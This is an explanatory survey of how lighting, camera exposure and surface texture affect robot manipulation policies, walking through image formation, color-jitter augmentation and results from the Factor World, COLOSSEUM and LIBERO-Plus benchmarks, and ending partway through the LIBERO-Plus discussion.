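# How Robot Manipulation Policies Respond to Changes in Lighting, Exposure and Background Texture

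## How light, exposure and surface texture reach a robot policy

A robot manipulation policy is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes camera images and returns movements for a robot arm. Researchers train most such policies by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task tens or hundreds of times while a computer records the images and movements, and the network learns to produce the movement that goes with each image. The trained policy may work well in the room where the recording took place, then fail in the same room after someone opens the blinds, changes the tablecloth or moves a lamp. These are appearance changes, in which the light, camera exposure, texture or color changes but the task, object positions and correct movement stay the same.

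A policy's only information about the room comes from the pixel values in an image. Moving a lamp changes those values, which may then change how the arm moves.

### From image to movement

Most experiments on this subject use one of two policy designs. One is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which starts as a vision-language model already trained on internet images and text. OpenVLA, an open 7-billion-parameter VLA (Kim et al., 2024), has three main parts. A visual encoder cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted patches and a written instruction, and outputs an action the way it would output text. The action is seven numbers that describe how the gripper should move, turn and open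 or close. Each number falls into one of 256 bins, and each bin has its own token in the model's vocabulary.

Other VLAs generate continuous actions instead of action tokens. According to *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025), π0 (pi-zero) does this with an added component that uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion.

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, proposed the other design. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers in the shape of a short action sequence and removes the noise in steps:

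A(k−1) = α · (A(k) − γ · ε(O, A(k), k) + fresh noise)

Here A(k) is the action sequence at noise level k, O is the encoded camera input, ε is a network's estimate of the noise still in the sequence, and α and γ set the step size. To train the network, the researchers add known noise to a demonstrated action sequence and penalize the squared error of the estimate. The robot carries out the first part of the finished sequence, then the policy generates a new sequence from new images.

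The encoded observation O stays the same through all the denoising steps, so any encoder error affects every step. In Chi and colleagues' version, each camera has its own encoder, a ResNet-18 (a small standard image network) that ends in a "spatial softmax". This layer reduces each learned feature to a point in the image, the average position at which the feature responds. A shadow might cause errors here because a feature that normally responds to the edge of a block could also respond to the edge of the shadow, which would move the point toward the shadow and change the actions accordingly.

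Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* that visual information reaches a diffusion policy's actions only through the encoder, so a change in brightness can alter the actions even when the geometry of the task does not change. The same is true of OpenVLA, whose language model receives the image only as encoded patches.

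The VLA may cope better because its encoder was trained on a vast range of internet photographs, while a ResNet-18 trained from scratch has processed only the demonstrations. But developers usually train the pretrained encoder further on robot data, because this raises success rates. In tests on a real arm, *OpenVLA* reports 69.7 percent success when the whole network was trained on robot data and 47.0 percent when the vision encoder stayed frozen. In a simulated task, Chi and colleagues reached 70 percent with a frozen pretrained encoder and 98 percent when the same encoder was gently trained further. Only experiments can show how much of the encoder's tolerance for odd lighting remains after this training.

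The robot data are usually narrow. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, describes a typical small dataset of 50 demonstrations of an arm putting a green ball in a basket, all recorded at about 500 lux, roughly the level of a well-lit office. OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 robot episodes from many laboratories, but its developers used only 10 to 150 demonstrations of the target task to adapt it to a new arm. Even the large collections offer little variety of light. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *RoboLight* that most of them come from laboratories with stable illumination. If the lamp never moves during training, the training objective does not penalize a policy for relying on the position of shadows.

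Two camera positions are common. A fixed third-person camera views the whole workspace, including the object, the table, the arm and its shadow, and often the wall. A wrist camera is mounted on the arm near the gripper, so its view changes with every movement, and the object fills much of the frame near the moment of grasping. The original OpenVLA takes a single third-person image. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant introduced in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), also passes wrist images through the same encoder. Changing a lamp will usually affect the images from both cameras, while changing the wall can leave the wrist image almost the same.

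### From lamp to pixel

The textbook model of an image, as Woo (2026), in *Albedo Drift*, states it, is a product taken at every pixel and in each color channel:

I = R × S

R is the surface color, or albedo, which is the share of incoming red, green or blue light that the surface reflects. S is the shading, or how much light reaches that point. When the light changes, only S changes. The model assumes a matte surface. Shiny surfaces add highlights that move as the lamp or the camera moves.

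For a single distant lamp, S is the lamp's strength times the cosine of the angle between the direction of the light and the surface normal, the line perpendicular to the surface. A surface gets no light from the lamp if it faces away from it or if an obstacle blocks the light, in which case the dark region is called a cast shadow. Real rooms also have ambient light, which arrives from all sides after bouncing off the walls and ceiling and adds roughly the same amount everywhere.

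The camera records only the product of the light reaching a surface and the surface's reflectance. As Woo notes, a bright light on a dark surface can produce the same values as a dim light on a pale one. If a patch of tablecloth comes out darker than before, the cloth may be darker or the lamp weaker, and it is impossible to tell which from the patch alone.

Next comes the camera. The raw sensor values are proportional to the light that fell on the sensor, and the processing chip then changes them in several steps, which Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, lay out in order. Four matter here:

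- Exposure, set by shutter time, gain and aperture, multiplies every value by the same number.
- Clipping cuts off whatever exceeds the sensor's maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1 and two surfaces measure 0.9 and 0.2. Double the exposure and they read 1.0 and 0.4: the darker surface doubled, the brighter one hit the ceiling, and no later step can recover the difference.
- White balance divides each color channel by one number, an estimate of the lamp's color in that channel, so that gray things look gray.
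- Gamma encoding bends the scale with a fixed curve that gives more of the available values to dark tones.

Each of these steps applies one rule to the entire frame, although some other steps, such as noise reduction and the correction for darker image corners, depend on position or neighboring pixels. Most cameras set exposure and white balance automatically, so they can cancel much of an overall change in room light before the image reaches the policy.

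Before gamma encoding, light has a very convenient property: it adds. The image of a scene under two lamps equals the image under one lamp plus the image under the other, pixel by pixel. Magar, Hertz and colleagues (2025), in *LightLab*, exploit this in a photo-editing method. They photograph a room with a lamp off and again with it on, and subtract, which leaves the lamp's own contribution. Then they recombine the parts at will:

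new image = α × ambient part + γ × c × lamp part

The numbers α and γ set the two strengths, and c holds one multiplier per color channel to represent the lamp's color. Robotics researchers use the same property to create new lighting conditions by adding recorded images together.

Adding images of a scene lit by separate sources gives the correct result only if the pixel values are linear. If a surface receives 0.20 from ambient light and 0.71 from a lamp, the total is 0.91. With a typical gamma of 2.2, the two parts are encoded as 0.48 and 0.86, which add up to 1.34, but the correct encoded value is 0.96. Ordinary PNG and JPEG files store encoded values, so anyone who wants to add lamps has to go back to the raw data.

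### A cube under a moved lamp

In a simple example, a matte white cube 10 cm high sits on a white table. The ambient light is 0.2, and a lamp of strength 1 shines from the right, 45 degrees above the table. Its light strikes the cube's top and right faces at 45 degrees. The cosine of 45 degrees is about 0.71, so each face receives 0.2 + 0.71, or about 0.91. The cube casts a shadow to its left. At 45 degrees a shadow is as long as the object is tall, so 10 cm of the table receives only the ambient 0.2.

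If the lamp moves to the mirror position on the left, the top face still meets the light at 45 degrees and stays at 0.91. The right face now points away from the lamp and drops to 0.2. The shadow moves to the other side of the cube.

With the lamp back on the right, halving the blue in all the light, including the ambient light, halves every blue value, both inside and outside the shadow.

| Surface | Lamp on the right | Lamp on the left | Lamp on the right, blue halved (blue channel) |
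|---|---|---|---|
| Top face | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Right face | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Table, 10 cm strip left of the cube | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Table, 10 cm strip right of the cube | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Halving the blue channel preserves every ratio within it, so the lit table is still about 4.5 times as bright as the shadow in that channel, and the edges stay where they were. Moving the lamp creates an edge between two faces that used to match and shifts the strong edge of the shadow. This is a different kind of disturbance for an encoder that locates objects by their edges. Moving the lamp hardly changes the total amount of light in the scene, so the reading from a light meter beside the cube, or the average over the image, might barely change.

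### What color jitter can imitate

The easiest defense against appearance changes is color jitter, a form of training augmentation that randomly alters each training image and leaves the demonstrated action unchanged. PyTorch's *ColorJitter*, a standard implementation, randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, applying a single brightness factor to the whole image. A copy of the π0 training code in Hugging Face's *preprocessing_pytorch.py* similarly multiplies the image by a random number between 0.7 and 1.3, then changes the contrast and saturation. If the stored values follow a gamma of 2.2, those limits correspond to scaling the light in the room by about 0.46 and 1.8, a fairly modest range compared with the difference between noon and dusk.

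A wider jitter range would help with brightness changes, but no range would help with a moved lamp, because jitter applies the same rule to every pixel. Pixels that start with equal values therefore end with equal values. The cube's top and right faces both start at 0.91, but moving the lamp leaves one at 0.91 and lowers the other to 0.20, which no single rule can reproduce. Exposure, white balance and gamma encoding also apply one rule to every pixel, so adjusting the camera cannot undo a moved lamp either.

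A change in the color of light is uniform across a scene only when all the light in the room changes together. If the lamp in the cube scene loses half its blue while the ambient light stays white, the blue value of lit surfaces falls from 0.91 to 0.55 but the shadow stays at 0.20, so only the lit part of the table turns yellowish. Dimming one lamp out of several has the same uneven effect on brightness. A colored spotlight in a white room therefore changes both the color and the spatial pattern of the light, and experiments that count it as a test of "color" mix the two.

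A test on a real arm partly supports this. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a simple policy (a ResNet-18 followed by a small network, so neither a VLA nor a diffusion policy) to put a plastic pear on a plate and to fit a square nut over a peg, using 200 demonstrations per task under white light. Without jitter, the policy completed 60 percent of attempts at the pear task and 85 percent at the nut task under the original light, 50 and 55 percent in dim light, and none under a side light with strong shadows. Adding jitter to the training raised the share of attempts that reached the area of the object under the side light from zero to 30 percent for the pear and 15 percent for the nut, but the policy still completed none of its 20 attempts at either task. In dim light, where jitter should have helped, success on the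 pear task fell from 50 percent to 10.

That is roughly what the cube predicts, but in the same experiment the policy trained with jitter also completed nothing under intense red, green and blue light, even though jitter varies color. Two explanations seem plausible. Pure red light leaves almost nothing in the green and blue channels, a much harsher change than a shift of hue, and multiplying an empty channel by any factor leaves it empty. The LED panel also stood at the side, so the colored conditions changed the direction of the light as well as its color. The experiment shows that jitter does not prevent failure under strong side light, but not how much of the failure is due to direction and how much to color.

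### Which surface changed

A new texture or paint color changes R in one region and leaves S unchanged, apart from a little light that bounces off the new surface onto its neighbors. Textures are therefore easier to study than lamps, because an experimenter can change only the table, whereas a new lamp changes how the object, the table and the wall all look.

It then matters whether the task depends on the surface. The object to be grasped is task-relevant because the policy has to find it, and may do so by its color. A change to the object counts as an appearance change only if it leaves the task intact. In Cowling's setup, the arm must pick the green ball and leave two red ones, so making the green yellower would be an appearance change, but painting the ball red would destroy the task. The table covering and the wall are irrelevant because the correct movement is the same for any pattern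 on them, so an ideal policy would ignore them.

Little in training teaches a real policy to ignore the table. The encoder processes every patch of the image, the table fills a good part of a third-person view, and in demonstrations from one room the table never varies. The table also surrounds the object, so it sets the contrast of the object's outline, and it catches the shadow. A wall does neither if it is far enough back. It therefore makes sense to treat the surfaces separately, as *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does by making object texture, table texture, background and lighting separate factors.

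### Measuring the damage

Researchers measure all this with rollouts. A rollout is one attempt at the task, from the start to success or a time limit; in Cowling's experiment it counts as a success if the green ball is in the basket within 30 seconds. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. Xie and colleagues define the generalization gap for a factor F as

gap = P(T) − P(F)

where P(T) is the success rate in the training environments and P(F) is the success rate after a shift in that factor alone. When the demonstrations come from a single room, P(T) is the success rate in the nominal condition, meaning the lighting and scene appearance of the recordings. A policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time there and 60 percent of the time on a new tablecloth has a gap of 30 percentage points for table texture.

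The gap depends on where a policy starts. One that succeeds only 20 percent of the time in its home conditions can lose at most 20 points, so it may look robust only because its success rate was already low. The gap also depends on the size of the shift, and there is no common unit for comparing a change in lighting with a change in texture. Real-robot tests are also small. By Cowling's calculation, an experiment with ten rollouts per condition would detect a true fall from 70 to 40 percent only about 12 times in 100. The result under the side light, no successes in 20 rollouts, is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 15 percent.

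## Two early studies that ranked lighting differently: Factor World and COLOSSEUM

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 changed one feature of a robot's surroundings at a time and ranked the changes by how much they lowered success. The policies they tested, chiefly RT-1, PerAct and RVT, predate the current VLAs, so their success rates are no guide to what a new robot can do. The rankings are still worth examining because they conflict. *Factor World* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) found lighting to be one of the easier changes for a real robot, while *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) listed it among the three most damaging, along with extra objects on the table and a new color for the object the robot handles.

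### Patterned paper and colored lamps

RT-1, the policy on Xie and colleagues' real robot, takes the last six camera images and a written instruction and outputs discretized movements. Its image encoder was pretrained on image classification rather than taken from a vision-language model, so RT-1 is a forerunner of VLAs rather than one itself. It was trained on more than 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills, with over 100 objects on three tables in three locations.

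In each of the test's six tasks, a mobile robot with cameras in its head had to pick up a named object, such as a soda can or a bag of chips, from the top of a cabinet. The researchers laid patterned paper on the cabinet to make three new table textures, and hung the same paper on the acrylic wall behind it to make three new backgrounds. They used bright LED lamps with colored filters to create two new lighting conditions, with tinted light and new shadows. They also added three sets of new distractors (objects irrelevant to the task) and set the robot's head at two new angles. They ran two trials of each task in each setting.

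The robot succeeded in 91.7 percent of trials without changes, 88.9 percent with new backgrounds, 83.3 percent with new lighting, 80.6 percent with new distractors, 52.8 percent with new table textures and 45.8 percent with new camera poses. The lighting figure is based on 20 successes in 24 trials, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 63 to 95 percent. The new lighting may therefore have had no effect, or it may have lowered the success rate by almost 30 points.

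The comparison between table and wall is unusually well controlled because the same paper was put on both. Performance fell 39 points with the paper under the objects and 3 points with it behind them. This may be partly because only the table borders the objects. It is also partly because the training data already contained many different backgrounds.

Results from Factor World, a simulator from the same team, give some support to that second explanation. The simulator adds 11 adjustable factors to 19 tasks from an older benchmark. The study used seven of the factors on three tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins, and opening a door. The policies were small convolutional networks trained on 1,000 or 2,000 scripted demonstrations, spread over 5 to 100 environments that each had their own random light, textures and positions. The researchers then tested the policies on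 100 newly sampled values of one factor at a time.

Lighting and distractors were again easy. New backgrounds were harder than either, unlike in the real-robot test, where the training data made them easier. Table texture and table position were harder still, and object texture, which the real-robot test did not include, was about as hard as camera position. More variety in training helped with every factor. The largest generalization gap was 40 points with 5 training environments, and every gap was below 10 points with 100.

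### Two changes at once, and what augmentation did

A new table texture alone left the real robot at 52.8 percent. Adding new distractors gave 50.0 percent, and adding a new background gave 55.6. In Factor World, Xie and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of factors and compared each with the worse of its two members:

(P(A+B) − min(P(A), P(B))) / min(P(A), P(B))

The result lay between −6 and +6 percent for 16 of the 21 pairs. New light combined with new distractors was slightly easier than the harder of the two alone. Factor World concluded that most factors do not compound, so researchers can study and fix them separately.

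The real-robot numbers are too coarse to support much of this, so the evidence comes mainly from the simulated pairs. If each change instead independently removed its own share of the successes, texture plus distractors would give 52.8 × 80.6 / 91.7, or about 46 percent. That is 17 successes in 36 rollouts, and the robot had 18.

The RT-1 policy behind these figures was trained with two kinds of augmentation, random cropping and photometric distortion, which is similar to color jitter. Cropping helped most with new camera poses, as expected, and with new table textures, which surprised the researchers. Photometric distortion helped with table texture on the robot and with object, table and background textures in the simulator. It imitates lighting changes most directly, yet the study does not single out lighting as a factor it helped with. On the real robot, new lighting had lowered performance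 by only 8 points, so there was little to recover.

Factor World tested the pretrained encoders R3M, which learned from videos of people, and CLIP, which learned from captioned internet images. Both did well in the training environments but much worse in new ones. R3M handled only new distractors well. CLIP did about as well as a network trained from scratch, except on new object textures, where it did better.

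### Twenty simulated tasks and fourteen changes

COLOSSEUM is a simulated benchmark built on 20 tasks from RLBench, a standard collection with tasks ranging from closing a box to emptying a dishwasher. It can vary 14 properties, including the color, texture and size of objects, the appearance of the table and walls, the camera pose, friction and mass. Textures come from a set of 213 and colors from a set of 20. To change the lighting, the program draws red, green and blue values between 0 and 0.5 and applies the resulting color to all three directional lamps around the scene. Low values darken the scene and unequal values tint it, but the shadows don't move because the lamps stay in place.

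COLOSSEUM (Pumacay et al.) tested five models. PerAct and RVT use depth cameras to build a 3D model of the scene. PerAct divides the space into small cubes, and RVT redraws the scene from fixed virtual viewpoints. Two others add a small trainable network to a frozen image encoder. One uses R3M, and the other uses MVP, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs. The fifth, VoxPoser, guides the arm with code written by a language model. It had no training on the tasks and could do only two of them. The other four models learned from 100 demonstrations per task, with the scene's appearance held fixed, and were then tested on 25 rollouts per task for each change.

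The benchmark's per-task results give these averages for PerAct and RVT, in percent, with the difference from the unchanged scene in brackets:

| Change | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 43.6 |
| Light color | 29.1 (−5.4) | 34.0 (−9.6) |
| Table texture | 23.2 (−11.3) | 45.2 (+1.6) |
| Table color | 30.4 (−4.1) | 30.0 (−13.6) |
| Wall texture | 33.5 (−1.0) | 46.4 (+2.8) |
| Color of the handled object | 24.0 (−10.5) | 26.0 (−17.6) |
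| Texture of the handled object (10 tasks) | 28.8 (−9.2) | 44.8 (+2.0) |
| Distractors | 27.1 (−7.4) | 18.8 (−24.8) |
| Camera pose | 36.3 (+1.8) | 42.2 (−1.4) |
| All changes together | 7.2 (−27.3) | 6.4 (−37.2) |

COLOSSEUM's main claim is that single changes lower a model's success rate by 30 to 50 percent of its original value, and all changes together lower it by more than 75 percent. The combined figure holds for both models in the table, which lost 79 and 85 percent. Most single changes affected these models less than the claimed range. New light, for example, lowered PerAct's success rate by 16 percent and RVT's by 22 percent.

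Relative losses can mislead when success rates are already low, as they were for the frozen encoders. MVP completed 3.4 percent of rollouts in the unchanged scene and 1.6 percent under new light, a relative loss of more than half but a difference of only about nine rollouts in 500. R3M started even lower, at 2.9 percent.

The averages also hide large changes on individual tasks. Under new lighting, RVT's success rate fell from 80 percent to zero at moving a coat hanger and rose from zero to 40 percent at stacking cups. With one training run per model and 25 rollouts per task, differences of a few points between factors do not mean much.

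COLOSSEUM's combined test suggests that the effects of individual changes compound, at least when many things change at once. If only the worst change mattered, PerAct would have succeeded about 23 percent of the time with everything changed, and RVT about 19 percent. The measured rates were 7.2 and 6.4 percent. If each change instead removes its own share of successes, the remaining shares can be multiplied together. Doing this for the seven changes that apply to all 20 tasks predicts 9.7 percent for PerAct and 6.4 for RVT, close to the measured rates. This check is rough because it uses averages over very different tasks. Pumacay and colleagues also trained PerAct on scenes with all the changes switched on. Its success rate in such scenes rose by 21 points but stayed below the 34.5 percent it reached in unchanged scenes.

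### A new color for the object itself

In both simulators, changing the appearance of the handled object was among the changes most harmful to performance, even when the object's shape and the instruction stayed the same. A test that varied only lighting and table texture would miss this weakness. Closing a box does not depend on the box's color, yet RVT's success rate fell from 80 percent to 8 percent when the color changed. Its success rate at opening a drawer fell from 64 percent to zero.

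On the ten tasks where COLOSSEUM can change both color and texture, RVT lost 12 points with a new color and none with a new texture. PerAct lost 9 points with either change.

In some COLOSSEUM tasks, recoloring an object may change what the robot has to do. The cup-stacking instruction, for example, names the target cup by its color. Recoloring the box or the drawer does not change the task, but the policies had come to rely on the color of those objects.

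### The replication on a real arm

Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four of the tasks with 3D-printed objects and a real Franka arm: sliding a block, placing a chess piece, putting a square on a peg and scooping up a cube. They trained one PerAct model on five real demonstrations per task and another in simulation on the same tasks. They then tested both models under the changes, with two variants of each change on the real arm. They used a single color-changing spotlight to change the lighting.

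For light color, table color, table texture, object texture and distractors, the two models' success rates differed by less than 5 points. The R² between simulated and real success averaged 0.614 across the factors. It was between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven factors, including light color and wall texture, and about 0.5 for table texture and the handled object's color. A new object color again caused the largest relative loss on the real arm, 82.6 percent.

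R² is weaker evidence here than it looks. Each value compares simulated and real success task by task under one change, with four tasks and three runs. It is high when the tasks that are hard in simulation are also hard in reality, which can happen even if the change lowers success far more in one than in the other. The small differences in success rate between simulation and reality are better evidence that the simulated light test was realistic.

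A further trial compared everyday scenes of a workbench, a dining table and a study table with counterparts assembled from the benchmark's own changes. PerAct slid the block successfully less often amid the ordinary clutter and light of the everyday scenes: in 12 percent of attempts versus 24 for the workbench, 46 versus 64 for the dining table, and 20 versus 36 for the study table.

### Why lighting moved up the ranking

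Measured in percentage points, lighting had similar effects in the two studies. RT-1 lost 8 points, PerAct 5 and RVT 10. Lighting ranks differently because the
other factors had different effects. RT-1 lost 39 points to table textures and 46 to camera poses, so its loss to lighting looks mild by comparison. PerAct and RVT rebuild the scene in 3D before they choose a movement, so a shifted camera barely affects them, and table textures didn't affect RVT either. Lighting therefore ranks higher for these models without doing more harm. Even so, it ranks only fifth for both among the twelve changes other than friction and mass. It is in COLOSSEUM's top three in large part because the ranking uses relative losses and includes models that hardly worked even before anything was changed.

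Policy type therefore explains much of the difference in rank, but there are exceptions. RVT lost 14 points when the table was a new plain color and none when it was patterned, although depth should make an object stand out from any tablecloth. One possible cause is that RVT and its successors redraw the scene on a black background, where, as *TGM-VLA* (Pu, Jiang and Yang, 2026) points out, dark objects lose their outlines. Dim light would have the same effect. Adding a second copy of each view with inverted colors raised success at setting up chess pieces from 12 to 30 percent. In COLOSSEUM's light test, though, the full TGM-VLA method beats the best earlier one by less than 2 points, so black backgrounds are probably not the main problem.

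The size of the change is harder to judge because each test varied lighting differently. The real-robot test used colored lamps and new shadows. Factor World varied the strength of the ambient and diffuse light between 0.2 and 0.8, with no tint. COLOSSEUM varied the color and strength of fixed lamps, down to near darkness. Nobody measured the light that reached the objects. Factor World's lighting test was also easier because its training and test lights came from the same range, while its test textures were new to the policy. Training in 100 environments exposes a policy to lighting close to almost every light in the test.

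The difference between simulated and real cameras cannot be the main reason the two studies ranked lighting differently. A real camera's automatic exposure may compensate for part of a brightness change that a simulator would pass on to the policy unaltered. But lighting was also easy in Factor World, which is a simulator, and PerAct's results under colored light were nearly the same on the real arm as in COLOSSEUM.

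The breadth of the training data is a better-supported explanation for the different rankings. RT-1 was trained on 115,000 demonstrations from three locations, with photometric distortion added, while COLOSSEUM's policies were trained on 2,000, all under the same lighting. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of breadth directly. Only 35 percent of their demonstrations came from the test setting; the rest showed other places and other skills, such as opening a fridge. A policy trained on that 35 percent alone did as well in familiar conditions as one trained on all the demonstrations, but clearly worse when the surroundings changed.

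A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Hyperbolic Multiview Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained RVT on 50 real demonstrations of picking up a toy bear. The policy succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, but in only 3 of 10 after the lighting changed. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the lighting change may have been harsher than the one RT-1 faced. Still, using a real camera did not prevent a narrowly trained policy from failing more often under new lighting. Neither early study tested VLAs or diffusion policies, so neither settles the question for them. LIBERO-Plus later produced a separate ranking for VLAs.

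### COLOSSEUM scores in 2026

Scores on the benchmark have roughly doubled since 2024. Pu and colleagues collected the results of six methods, all of which work from 3D scenes (success in percent; the average covers 14 settings, including one with no visual change):

| Model | Average | Light color | Table texture | Color of handled object | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | 27.9 | 29.1 | 23.2 | 24.0 | 7.2 |
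| RVT | 35.4 | 34.0 | 45.2 | 26.0 | 6.4 |
| RVT-2 | 56.7 | 58.0 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 15.6 |
| SAM2Act | 61.9 | 70.3 | 68.2 | 62.1 | 18.5 |
| BridgeVLA | 64.0 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 60.5 | 18.7 |
| TGM-VLA | 68.8 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 65.3 | 24.3 |

In every row, success is lower with a recolored object than under colored light. From RVT-2 onward, the success rates for light and table texture are within about 2 points of each other. Better models score higher in every column, but even the best one fails three times out of four when everything is changed at once.

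HyperMVP, the method of Yang and colleagues, ranks lower. It gives RVT an additional encoder, pretrained on 200,000 3D scans and models. The researchers report scores of 47.5 percent on average and 11.2 percent with all changes combined, compared with 35.6 and 5.3 percent for 3D-MVP, the best earlier method in their comparison, which did no better than plain RVT. TGM-VLA, also from March 2026, scored more than twice as high as HyperMVP with all changes combined. There is no agreed leaderboard, and in August *BridgeVLA++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still described BridgeVLA as state of the art on COLOSSEUM.

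*FOCI Policy* (2026) takes a different approach. Its system uses pretrained vision models to estimate the positions of the relevant objects, then plans only how those objects should move relative to each other. On six COLOSSEUM tasks with all changes active, it completed 25.3 percent of rollouts, compared with 20.1 percent for BridgeVLA and 21.4 percent for ActiveVLA, a model similar to BridgeVLA. It used one demonstration per task, while the other two used 100. In unchanged scenes it completed 58.9 percent, compared with almost 97 percent for the others, so its smaller drop partly reflects its lower starting point.

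*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a successor to COLOSSEUM aimed at current policies, uses 28 one-arm and two-arm tasks, with 200 rollouts for every combination of task and change. It compares π0.5, a VLA with a 400-million-parameter image encoder, with ACT, a policy whose ResNet-18 encoder has about 11 million parameters and no pretraining. Visual changes lowered ACT's success by about 29 percent and π0.5's by 8 to 10 percent. The researchers attribute π0.5's smaller drop to its pretraining and larger encoder. But in unchanged scenes, π0.5 succeeded less often than ACT, at 21 percent versus 29 percent on one-arm tasks and 13 percent versus 45 percent on two-arm tasks.

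COLOSSEUM V2 also tested ACT on a real arm, on five tasks under seven conditions, including colored light and a recolored object. Simulated success predicted real success only moderately, with an R² of 0.49. The share of its success that ACT kept under each change differed by an average of 12 percentage points between simulation and reality. Light color is the only lighting factor in V2, as in the original.

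## LIBERO-Plus: ten vision-language-action models under changed light and textures

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs on altered copies of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that developers use to train and compare many such models. New lighting lowered the models' success rates by an average of 30 percentage points, and new background textures lowered them by 23. The losses varied widely between models. Under new lighting, one model lost 6 points and another lost 72.

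### Forty tasks, 10,030 variants

LIBERO consists of 40 tasks in which a simulated Franka Panda arm moves household objects. The usual setup, as described by Yang and colleagues, who trained their illumination-robust diffusion policy on LIBERO, has a fixed third-person camera, a wrist camera and 50 human demonstrations per task. The tasks form four suites of ten. According to *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), the Spatial suite varies the objects' positions, the Object suite varies the objects themselves, and the Goal suite varies what the robot must do with them. The Long suite combines all three kinds of variation in multi-stage tasks. The test scenes look the same as those in the demonstrations, and several VLAs complete more than 95 percent of rollouts.

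Fei and colleagues generated variants of these tasks by changing one of seven things: the layout of the objects, the position of the third-person camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background textures or the quality of the image. The light category has four components:

- Diffuse color is the red, green and blue strength of the light that surfaces scatter, so it sets both tint and brightness.
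- Direction is where the main parallel light comes from.
- Specular strength is how bright the highlights on shiny surfaces are.
- Shadows of the arm and the objects are either on or off.

The background category has two components. Changing the "scene theme" replaces the room's textures with others from a collection of 950, so a painted wall might become brick. Changing the "surface appearance" alters the tabletop or the floor.

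Unlike COLOSSEUM, LIBERO-Plus also changes where the light comes from, so it covers more of what happens in a real room. But it never recolors the object the robot handles or varies camera exposure. The closest thing to an exposure fault is the image-quality category's artificial fog, which brightens the picture and lowers its contrast.

Each variant also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, which Fei and colleagues set by running four of the ten models on every variant. Level 1 means that all four succeeded and Level 5 that none did. The level therefore doesn't measure how far a lamp moved or how strange a texture looks, and the success of those four models falls from level to level by definition. The scale is more useful for other models. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a VLA that keeps a video of its recent past succeeded on 90.5 percent of trials at Level 1 and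 56.3 percent at Level 5, where all four older models had failed.

Yin and colleagues also point out that in every category except language, the model's instruction ends with a tag such as "table 1", left over from the name of the variant. A test with a new tablecloth therefore also makes the instruction slightly odd. The effect is probably small for OpenVLA-OFT, whose actions depend little on its instructions.

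### The ten models

Five of the ten models are OpenVLA or models derived from it. OpenVLA-OFT appears in three versions: the standard one, one without the wrist camera, and one trained on all four suites together rather than on each suite separately. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT after further training by trial and error in the simulator. Of the other five, π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens. NORA is a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. WorldVLA learns to predict the next camera image as well as the next action. UniVLA predicts abstract actions learned from video, which a small add-on network converts into arm movements.

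These are the success rates from Fei and colleagues' first round of tests, in percent, with the difference from unchanged LIBERO in brackets:

| Model | Wrist camera | Unchanged | New light | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | yes | 97.1 | 85.8 (−11.3) | 92.4 (−4.7) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites together | yes | 97.6 | 91.6 (−6.0) | 83.6 (−14.0) |
| RIPT-VLA | yes | 97.5 | 87.9 (−9.6) | 90.4 (−7.1) |
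| π0 | yes | 94.2 | 79.6 (−14.6) | 78.5 (−15.7) |
| π0-FAST | yes | 85.5 | 73.0 (−12.5) | 67.7 (−17.8) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | no | 95.3 | 68.2 (−27.1) | 92.5 (−2.8) |
| UniVLA | no | 95.2 | 59.1 (−36.1) | 80.0 (−15.2) |
| WorldVLA | no | 79.1 | 29.4 (−49.7) | 14.5 (−64.6) |
| NORA | no | 87.9 | 31.0 (−56.9) | 50.5 (−37.4) |
| OpenVLA | no | 76.5 | 4.4 (−72.1) | 25.3 (−51.2) |

New backgrounds caused the smallest average loss of the seven categories. The average loss was about 30 points for new light and for a changed object layout, and about 60 for a moved camera and for a new starting pose. Fei and colleagues therefore describe the models as fairly resilient to changes in light and background, which they regard as superficial. That description fits OpenVLA-OFT well but OpenVLA poorly, because OpenVLA lost nearly as much under new light as it did with a moved camera.

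The ten models also differ in which of the two appearance changes hurt them more. Light did more damage to six of them and background to four. Four of the ten are versions or descendants of OpenVLA-OFT, so an average over the ten reflects that family as much as VLAs in general.

### Why the benchmark's two tables disagree

The final benchmark tests the same models on a different set of variants, and the figures differ. OpenVLA scores 8.1 percent under new light and 34.8 percent with new backgrounds, OpenVLA-OFT 88.7 and 93.3, and π0 85.0 and 81.4. Fei and colleagues first generated 14,000 candidate variants, 500 for each suite in each category. They then removed those that all or most models had solved and balanced the components within each category. Of the 10,030 variants left, 1,142 change the light and 1,076 the background.

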